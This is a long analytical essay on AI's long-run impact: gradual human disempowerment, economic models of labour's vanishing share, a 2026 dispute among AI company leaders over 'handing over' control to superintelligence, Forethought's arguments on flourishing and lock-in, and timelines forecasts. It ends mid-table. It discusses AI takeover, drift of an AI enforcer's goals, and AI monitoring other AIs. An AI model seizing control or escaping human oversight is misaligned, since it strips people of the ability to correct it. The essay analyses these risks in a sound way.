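Someone in a rich city can buy coffee every morning because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by providing it. The customer can afford it because somebody else needs their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence does more to keep the economy useful to people than deliberate steering, such as boycotts and strikes.

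If AI does the work, the money goes to whoever owns the AI. Companies may adopt it even if their managers dislike the results, since a firm that waits for human approval will be slower than its rivals. Employers also pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but face few similar costs for AI. People who expect AI to take over an occupation have less reason to train for it, which leaves fewer skilled people to compete with AI.

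States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this has given citizens some leverage. A government that wanted productive workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines could fund the state, guard it and run its offices. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources instead of taxes and can be less responsive to their citizens.

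Culture also depends on people, who pass on its ideas and customs. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would eventually have no believers left. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulates, such a belief could keep spreading. A mostly harmless early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting were then enough to bring out a similar personality in models from other companies.

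### Why the three might not correct each other

Companies can influence the public opinion that people hope will restrain both companies and governments. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes. An AI company that profits from replacing workers could spend some of the profit lobbying against rules that protect them. If the lobbying succeeds, the company will have more to spend the next year.

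Using one institution to repair another can also make people more vulnerable. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can still buy things, but they now rely on the government's payments, while it no longer relies on their taxes. They have more to lose by opposing it and less to withhold from it. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. The payments reduce the economic problem, but citizens now depend on the state continuing to care about them when it no longer needs them.

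This explains why people might lose influence, but not how fast. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several things to measure, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major company decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how complicated laws become. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption could fail if, for example, mass unemployment caused a political crisis that stopped companies from building data centres.

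### What people would keep

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The table applies the four measures to both.

| Measure | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of existing people | Most or all survive | Many could die, possibly everyone |
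| Welfare of existing people | Could be better than today | Much worse, as people struggle to afford necessities |
| Human control | Elections and private property continue but hardly affect the collective future | None |
| Share of attainable value | Very small, if the AI economy produces little that people value | Close to zero, on the same assumption |

Relative disempowerment resembles the comfortable but powerless future that Nesov expects, except that it can happen without anyone seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures use modern tools to produce remarkable work and reach a wider audience, but the cultures have little influence over the countries around them.

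Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. People might have unlimited entertainment, because thinking would be cheap, but be unable to afford somewhere to live. Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction plausible. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. Critch put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050.

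People who value human control would lose almost as much if humans lost control but stayed comfortable as they would under absolute disempowerment. They might not notice until it was too late to object, because GDP would be growing and shops would be full. People who judge outcomes by lives and welfare would be alarmed only by absolute disempowerment.

### How labour's share can vanish while wages hold

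*We Won't be Missed*, by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), gives reasons to doubt that people would become destitute. It models an economy in which computers can do all useful work, given enough computing power. Some work, such as producing energy or advancing science, is a "bottleneck", meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. Other work, such as hospitality or live performance, may stay with people because growth doesn't depend on it.

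In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*).

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to do everything that people do, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing power. People earn what their work saves in computing, so total wages are *A* × *H* and labour's share of income is

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

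Suppose that *A* is $1 trillion a year and *H* is 60 units. If computing power grows from 40 units to 40,000, the model gives these results:

| Computing power (*Q*) | Total income | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $100 trillion | $60 trillion | 60% |
| 400 | $460 trillion | $60 trillion | 13% |
| 4,000 | $4,060 trillion | $60 trillion | 1.5% |
| 40,000 | $40,060 trillion | $60 trillion | 0.15% |

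Total wages never fall, but in the last row, a year-long strike by everyone would reduce income by only 0.15%. By contrast, Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today. Workers could therefore keep their pay but lose the bargaining power that, according to Kulveit and colleagues, made institutions take notice of them.

The share could fall much further. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all our computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

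Restrepo also shows that total wages in this model can't fall below what they were before AI. If they did, some workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn what they used to. Individual workers could still earn less than before. If AI suddenly learned to do the last task that only translators could do, translators' wages would drop at once.

The argument also assumes that skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI still needs land and energy, and AI companies might bid up the price of both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply, and that wages and rents together would still rise even if it didn't. That would help a farmer who owns her fields, but not one who rents them. Absolute disempowerment is therefore most likely where land or energy stays scarce and most people own little of it.

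### Who would own the machines

In the last row of the table, 99.85% of income goes to the owners of computers. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that these owners would be a small and shrinking group unless governments intervened. They build on the economist Thomas Piketty, who claimed in 2013 that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns.

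Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers to operate them. As the rich accumulated more machines, each machine earned less and the workers earned more, which limited inequality. Robots that need no operators would remove that limit, so inequality could grow in the future as Piketty described.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The richest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, while the poorest half own 1%. Many poorer Americans have most of their wealth in a house, which would contribute nothing to an automated economy. Trammell and Patel suggest that the coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95 even if everyone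 saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Small differences in returns would widen the gap further. If one fortune grows by 30% a year and another by 25%, the ratio between them grows by 4% a year (1.30 / 1.25 = 1.04). After a century, that ratio is about 50 times larger (1.04¹⁰⁰). Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines that make their plentiful labour more productive.

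The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), picks out two claims in this argument: that labour's share of income will fall to zero, and that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. It helps to consider them separately, because if everybody owned an equal share of the computers, labour's share could be zero and incomes could still be equal.

In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a member of Kulveit's group suggests that the human share of capital might also fall towards zero, because AI systems would understand new kinds of investment better than human owners could. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites England's landed aristocrats, who started the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were people with the same legal rights to own property, and governments could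 refuse to give AI systems those rights.

### Whether voters could share the gains

The gains would be large enough to make everyone rich. In the last row of the table, a 1% tax on the owners' income would raise $400 trillion, more than six times all wages combined. Restrepo suggests funding a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

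However, owners can move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new money into the other country, at a return of 5% a year the investor will have twice as much there as in the first country after around a decade. At 100% a year, which may be possible when robots build robots, this happens within a year. The country with the lowest taxes might soon outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful for others to punish. Taxing capital heavily would therefore require most countries to cooperate before any of them got that far ahead.

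Voters would also need to keep control of a state that no longer needed their work. Trammell and Patel answer that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that advanced technology may spread that ability widely. They compare shared power to physical fitness, which people used to get from their jobs and now have to get at the gym. With some imagination, societies could find new ways to keep power widely shared.

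The member of Kulveit's group replied that engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten data centres. A government that feared its citizens would also have a reason to want fewer of them or to watch them more closely. I think this reply is right, because threatening mass murder is a poor substitute for voting, and anyone who could carry out the threat would endanger other citizens first.

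Oil states offer some evidence of what happens when a government has a large income besides taxes. Many are autocracies, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so strong institutions may survive a windfall if they exist beforehand. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials, and AI could remove all of those needs at about the same time. Redistribution looks most feasible if citizens secure their share while governments still depend on them, although rules that nobody could later undo might also lock in bad values.

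### The dispute over "handoverism"

People could lose control in this way without anybody choosing it, but in November 2026 leaders of AI companies argued about whether some of their colleagues would do so deliberately. Critics call the idea that people should cede decisions to superintelligent systems "handoverism".

On 25 November, the news site Axios reported that this view was common inside Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios's unnamed sources said that some employees associated with chief executive Dario Amodei agreed that people will and should hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had consistently supported human oversight. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea was a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, though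 not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good. Ball works for a competitor, so his description isn't neutral evidence about Anthropic.

Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea". Supporters of autocracy have always claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubts this, but thinks people shouldn't give up self-determination even if it were true, and he applies the same argument to government by AI.

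He distinguished governing people from automating tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view of task automation is "mixed". Automation could save many lives, but he would consider limits where it destroys jobs too quickly or where AI builds its own successors. Anthropic doesn't expect that its Claude models could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. He also accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

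The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* cites two earlier remarks that Amodei didn't address. In a February interview with The New York Times, he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. That could fit his distinction if he meant tasks such as diagnosing patients. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. This is harder to reconcile with human government, but predicting something isn't the same as wanting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is often critical of AI companies, said that as far as he knew, the denial matches Amodei's other public statements.

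Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests a different problem with the distinction: governing consists largely of tasks. Suppose AI systems advise a minister on which law to pass, draft it, explain to judges what it means and detect who breaks it. Each step is an automated task, and the minister still signs the law. But if nobody in the government could do these things without AI, or tell when AI had done them badly, people would be governing in name only. Amodei therefore needs a way to decide which tasks should stay with people even when AI does them better.

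### The companies' proposals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already posted in early November that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress" (quoted in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). Later that month he said offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". Alexandr Wang of Meta also rejected a "handover" in a post on 22 November, three days before the Axios report.

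Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it.

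They want to set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next word, on average, as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely words, so a lower number is better. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

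Amodei published a proposal for a law a few hours earlier. Unlike OpenAI's plan, it would let someone outside the companies, either a public agency or a licensed tester, block the training or release of a model. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.

Mowshowitz doubts that any company has a stable alternative to a handover, and sums up the companies' position as "The Plan is No Plan". He says most leaders of AI companies know that people don't want a handover, but have nothing better to offer than gradual improvements to current safety methods and vague talk of democracy. The computer scientist Boaz Barak offers one of the more detailed alternatives, which is to use well-behaved AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. But Barak thinks the current path leads to a loss of control, and Mowshowitz points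 out that Barak's alternative needs a cap on the speed of progress that nobody knows how to set.

The criticism of OpenAI's proposal is fair, because the proposal has no means of enforcement. It is less fair to Amodei's, although a law in one country would not bind companies elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which give up some of AI's benefits to preserve human influence could fall behind those that don't. Mowshowitz would prefer not to build superintelligence at all. That would require the same international agreement, though inspectors might find a ban easier to check than a limit that keeps changing.

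## Why a safe transition could still waste most of the future's value

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that humanity could waste most of what it might have achieved even if governments agree on limits that work, AI systems never seize power, and people still decide their own future a thousand years from now. The essay opens a series that he and Fin Moorhouse wrote for the research organisation Forethought.

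### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill splits the expected value of the long-run future into two factors. Surviving (*S*) is the probability that no catastrophe this century leaves the future with almost no value. Flourishing (*F*) is the share of attainable value that the future would reach on average without such a catastrophe. The expected value is then roughly

*S* × *F*.

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) counts humanity as surviving only if the future achieves at least a thousandth of the value of the best feasible future. If value grows in proportion to resources, an AI takeover that left everyone alive and comfortable would fall far below that threshold, so humanity would not have "survived" in this sense.

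MacAskill's example uses an 80% chance of surviving and a 10% level of flourishing, which are close to his own views. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of the best feasible one. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising flourishing from 10% to only 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10%.

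In general, the ratio between the two gains is

*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*).

The first four rows of the table use Forethought's figures. The last row shows the result for someone who is very pessimistic about AI but expects people to do well if they survive.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
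| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |
| 5% | 50% | 0.05 |

Poor flourishing is a bigger problem than failing to survive whenever *S* is greater than *F*. Forethought's best guess is that it is about 100 times bigger, but in the last row, failing to survive is the bigger problem by a factor of 19.

The ratio also holds only if solving one problem doesn't change the other. In MacAskill's example, making survival certain gains just 2 points because the future it saves is only 10% as good as it could be. If later generations were going to fix that anyway, it would gain 20 points. People who expect humanity to sort out its values once it is safe therefore have a good reason to put survival first. The rest of the series mostly argues against this expectation.

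### Why the target may be small

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible one. They define these shares by comparing gambles, so a future falls short of half if a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than that future for certain.

Most people would refuse that coin flip if the alternative were what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia. In this utopia, a hundred billion happy people live almost as they please, on Earth or elsewhere, with no wars and very little suffering. But its inhabitants could be making a terrible mistake without noticing, as many slave-owning societies did. Opponents of abortion and opponents of factory farming each believe the world is making such a mistake now.

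Digital minds are one example. If people own them as they own software today, those minds might have much worse lives than they could have had. If digital minds get the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and take control, which would be a disaster if something about human values is especially important. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen notes that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for minds we regard mainly as tools.

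People also disagree about what makes a life go well. Carlsmith pointed out that values that agree on everyday questions can diverge when taken to extremes. People who care only about pleasure would see galaxies full of scholars and friends as a waste of energy. They would prefer galaxies full of passive bliss, which would be nearly worthless to people who also care about knowledge and friendship.

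Yudkowsky made a similar argument about AI systems that lack one human value, but here the people in charge may have all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill model the danger by giving a future a random score between 0 and 1 on each of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and multiplying the scores. Their figures fit a model with five factors. The average score on each factor is 0.5, but the average value of the future is

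0.5⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 0.03.

The best future in a thousand scores about 0.48. The average future has about 6.5% of that value, and only about 1.6% of futures have at least half of it.

The result depends on the number of factors, which nobody knows. With three, the average future would have about 15% of the value of the best future in a thousand, and with ten it would have about 2%. The result also depends on whether the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about everything else. If all five scores were always equal, the average value would be about 0.17, roughly five times the average for independent scores. The model shows how a future that does fairly well on everything could lose most of its value, but we can't use it to estimate how likely that is.

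### What happens to distant galaxies

On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use. A perfect society that filled only one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies would therefore waste nearly all of the future's potential value. What people do on Earth would matter little, except through its influence on what happens elsewhere.

Reaching those galaxies wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the best use of a star produces 100 times as much value as an ordinary good use. A civilisation that put every star to ordinary good use would achieve 1% of the possible value. It would have to put about half of its stars to the best use to reach 50%.

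There is little evidence for such large differences. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. *Against Maxipok*, a summary of later work on the subject, also mentions contrary evidence that perceived intensity tends to rise with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds only the same small amount. We can infer little from either finding about minds that nobody has built. But on a linear view, if there is even a modest chance that some uses are vastly better than others, those uses account for most of the expected value.

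### Agreement

Engineers build aeroplanes even though almost no arrangement of metal can fly. People could likewise achieve most of the future's potential value by aiming for it, even if few possible futures would qualify. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers two ways this could happen.

The first way to avoid this waste is for most people with power to arrive at the right moral view and act on it. Today's broad agreement that health and wealth are good is weak evidence that they will, because both help with almost any goal. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and views that are close now may end up far apart after much more of it.

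Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but they couldn't make anyone want the advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might not care that, after a million years of reflection, they would give the money to a stranger instead.

If objective moral facts exist, careful thinkers may discover them, but the facts could be so strange that most people would refuse to act on them. If there are no such facts, people with different starting points have no obvious reason to converge. Even two people who wanted as much happiness as possible would have to agree on what happiness is, which minds produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. A reader of *Against Maxipok* was more hopeful about people who want to do whatever is right but aren't sure what that is, since they could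 share their evidence and move closer together. Sharing evidence wouldn't help if one person simply wanted to help chickens and another wanted to help cows.

Billionaires' giving offers little support for the idea that wealth might make people more generous. The idea is that once people had everything they wanted for themselves, even a slight wish to do good could decide how they spent the rest. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of the $800 billion a year their wealth would earn at a 5% return. People may also never run out of selfish wishes, since someone might want to live twice as long or collect galaxies.

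### Bargains

The second way requires only that some people aim at the right thing and can trade with everyone else. For example, if most people want a common-sense utopia and a few want as much happiness as the universe can hold, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other 20 billion galaxies. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought considers this the more promising way, partly because superintelligence could make contracts that nobody can break.

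Such a bargain works because the majority is easy to satisfy. If both groups instead want as many galaxies as possible for different purposes, a group with 1% of the galaxies can expect to achieve about 1% of what it values. It could do better if the same resources served both purposes, for example by supporting minds that are both blissful and wise. But the most efficient way to produce bliss probably isn't the most efficient way to produce wisdom.

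Bargaining also allows threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless people who do care hand over their galaxies. If suffering matters more than happiness, the harm from carrying out a few such threats could outweigh much of the good in the future. A majority could also ban whatever a minority values most. And if only a handful of people hold power, there may be no one with the right values to take part in the bargaining.

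MacAskill once estimated flourishing at below 1%. The arguments about agreement and trade raised his estimate to close to 10%, and after more analysis he settled on 5–10%. These figures are judgements rather than calculations. His first figure would have made the ratio in his example at least 396 instead of 36.

### How an early choice could become permanent

People could correct a poor start if they had long enough, but Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) explains how lock-in might prevent them. Lock-in is an event after which things can still change, but far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely.

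A government that wanted to keep its constitution forever could train an AI to understand and enforce it, put that AI in charge of robot police and soldiers, and store copies in many places. As the AI learned, officials could reload the original version to ask what the constitution meant and to check that the newer version was still loyal.

Rulers have always died, and their successors have often had different goals. A ruler who could upload their mind or extend their life indefinitely might never need a successor. Such a ruler could also design new citizens, digital or biological, who would approve of the regime, so it would not need secret police. Forethought worries that the people most likely to win absolute power are unusually cruel or narcissistic, and that a dictator would never have to listen to good arguments against their views.

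Lock-in could happen without a dictator if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, because whoever claimed them first could keep them. Forethought estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Control of the Solar System's resources alone might be enough to settle who is in charge. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in the series, a country or company that seized them could have a billion times the energy Earth gets from sunlight, and could outgrow its rivals without fighting them.

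A small group could use a temporary advantage to stay in power for much longer. Suppose it can hold power for 10 years and uses them to secure another 20, then uses those to secure another 40. After ten steps, it would have ruled for 10,230 years. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But if each step had a 10% chance of failure, the group would have only a 35% chance of completing all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). To last, it would have to reduce that risk over time. The early steps could come quickly if AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts.

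Some people doubt that anything except extinction has predictable effects over millions of years. Forethought replies that a misaligned AI would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run is already judging one civilisation to be worse than another. Even extinction might not leave the universe empty. Forethought gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived, and about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this region of space if nobody from Earth did.

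This is a good reply to people who worry about takeover, but it doesn't show that values would stay fixed. One reader of *Against Maxipok* pointed out that an AI guarding a constitution would keep learning about the world, and that this could change the meaning of the concepts in its goals. Checking the AI against its original version might catch this, if the original could understand what the later version had learned.

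### If a happy Solar System is enough

Many people would reject the linear view because it implies that a 0.1% chance of the best feasible future, with painless extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds this absurd may think that value saturates, which means that each extra galaxy adds less value until more resources hardly matter. If common-sense utopia has 80% of the attainable value, and people have an 80% chance of reaching it, surviving and flourishing are equally large problems.

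Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that most saturating views still make the target small. If value levels off across the universe as a whole, our own civilisation is probably a tiny part of the total, because the universe is likely to contain a great many others. A small enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so such a view is close to linear in practice.

Perhaps only the value that humanity adds levels off. Suppose that one happy solar system reaches half of the maximum for good things, and that bad things level off separately in the same way. If a civilisation filled 10²¹ star systems with happiness but just one contained equally intense misery, its total score would be at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. On this view, it is easy to create enough happiness for a high score but almost impossible to keep suffering low enough.

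The target is large only if people subtract the bad from the good before the total levels off. In that case, a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness would cancel out, and adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that hard to believe. But the linear view implies that people should accept a 99.9% chance of extinction, which is at least as hard to believe, so these examples don't clearly favor the linear view.

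People could give some weight to each view, but the result depends on how they compare them. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a cautious plan and an ambitious one:

| Plan | Best feasible future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

Suppose the dystopia is as bad as the best future is good. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, as it might be on a linear view, the cautious plan scores 0.05 and the ambitious one 0.6. If it is worth 0.8, the cautious plan scores 0.77 and the ambitious one still scores 0.6. A third view, on which nothing limits how bad things can get, might put the dystopia at −10,000, which would give the ambitious plan a score of about −999. Averaging the three views favours the cautious plan, while another method that Moorhouse and MacAskill consider plausible favours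 the ambitious one. They draw no strong conclusion about which method is right.

### Best by whose standard

A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, which summarizes the same argument, observed that people disagree about what "best" means, although more careful thought might change that. The reader added that whoever controlled the first superintelligence might prefer a future in which they could bully everyone.

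MacAskill replies that his argument doesn't need objective moral facts. Someone who rejects them can replace "the best future" with "the future I would prefer after ideal reflection". The argument then works for each person separately, but, as with Soares's scale of futures, two people's percentages may not measure the same thing. Under some moral views, certain futures can't be compared, so no percentage can be calculated.

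The flourishing score could also fall when humanity's prospects improve, because it is measured against the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill define that as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so only one future in 10,000 would be better. An extraordinary future with a one-in-100,000 chance would be too unlikely to set the standard, but it would set the standard if its chance rose to one in 1,000. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing actions against one fixed standard than for tracking how well humanity is doing.

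MacAskill would aim for what he calls "viatopia", a society that has very little risk of catastrophe and many moral outlooks, and that keeps enough options open to work out where to go next. He doesn't want anyone to choose an ideal future now. People who disagree about the best future could still support viatopia, unless they were sure enough of their own answer to impose it.

### Whether survival should still come first

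Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, people acting for the good of everyone should maximise the chance of an "OK" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example where following this rule does harm. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. Under Maxipok, people should choose the world government, even though this lowers the future's expected value from 99% to 95% of what it would be with neither the risk nor the government.

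One critic answered that Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. The critic also suspected that most bad forms of lock-in would destroy more than 90% of the future's value and so already count as existential catastrophes. Forethought expects different groups to control different parts of space, which would allow many intermediate outcomes. Another reader thought this could support Maxipok, because with enough separate groups, good and bad choices would average out, and the main task would be to survive until the division.

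There is also a practical case for putting survival first. A third reader pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. People who care especially about those alive today have another reason to prioritize survival, and MacAskill accepts that obligations to people alive today count.

Forethought has a less obvious argument on the other side, which is that a world that needs saving is probably in poor shape. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. A well-run one has a 2% risk of catastrophe and 19% flourishing, and a badly run one has a 38% risk and 1% flourishing. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, so the future they have saved has an expected value of

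0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%,

not the 10% average of the two.

MacAskill claims only that work on flourishing and work on survival deserve priority "in the same ballpark". Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times harder to improve, and that these roughly cancel out. Taken literally, that would leave flourishing about 100 times more important because of its greater scale. MacAskill does not go that far because he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve it. A laboratory can work on alignment by itself, but fair rules for digital minds or distant galaxies may need laws and treaties on subjects that few voters care about.

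Such work may also take years to produce results, as AI safety research did, so Forethought thinks it is more promising if human-level AI is at least three years away.

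## When superintelligence could arrive: models, measurements and surveys

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In April and May of that year, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a panel of experts about a similar milestone, and their median date was 2050. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from what is happening inside AI companies, and the most striking evidence of that kind came out after the panel had answered.

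### Three ways to date an automated coder

The AI Futures Project's model simulates how fast a leading AI company can improve its software. Researchers, chips and AI systems all contribute, and better AI systems contribute more. The model measures progress in "effective compute", the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for better methods. If researchers learn to train an equally capable system with half the computing power, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

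To estimate when an automated coder could arrive, the forecasters need to know how much effective compute it would take. They can't measure that, so they infer it from trends they can measure. Until August 2026 they used only one trend, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR measures this by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, then finding the task length at which an AI system succeeds, say, 80% of the time. Second Thoughts' 2025 blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains why this was useful. AI systems quickly learn to get near-perfect scores on most tests, so no single test covers many years. METR combined tasks that take people a second with tasks that take them eight hours, which let it plot very weak and very strong systems on one graph.

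On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours at 80% success in early 2026. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need to manage three-year tasks, but he cut that to one year after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. With 2,000 working hours in a year, going from 4 hours to a year takes

log₂(2,000 / 4) ≈ 9 doublings,

or three years at his estimate of four months per doubling. People who expect each doubling to come faster than the last get much earlier dates, and the trend so far can't show who is right. The forecasters also admit that they don't know which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does.

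*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore adds two other trends, coding speed-up and revenue. The coding speed-up is how much faster AI makes engineers at AI companies work. The forecasters prefer this trend because they have a clearer idea of how large the speed-up would be once AI could replace the engineers.

They note that the leading company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. They guess how much the first company with an automated coder would earn and work out when the trend would reach that amount. If revenue had to grow 20-fold, that would take 1.3 years at the past rate of tenfold a year, or 1.7 years at sixfold a year, which is closer to what they now expect. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

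Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three trends, which he found somewhat reassuring. However, he chose the inputs for each, and the group concedes that its members may have been unconsciously biased towards inputs that fit their existing views.

### The coding speed-up, worked by hand

A speed-up of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so the simple version of this method assumes that the excess over 1x grows exponentially. Let *u* be today's speed-up, *U* the speed-up at which AI could replace the engineers, and *d* the time in which the excess doubles. The wait is then

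*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median inputs were a speed-up of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20x. That gives

5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months,

which is May 2028.

Each input is uncertain. A METR experiment measured a speed-up of only 1.04–1.2x, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an internal survey that April, Anthropic staff reported an average speed-up of 4x, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. The gain above 1x had therefore grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Correcting for an unusually strong new model lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly because researchers he respects thought progress was slower. The table changes one input at a time.

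| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Speed-up needed | Wait | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
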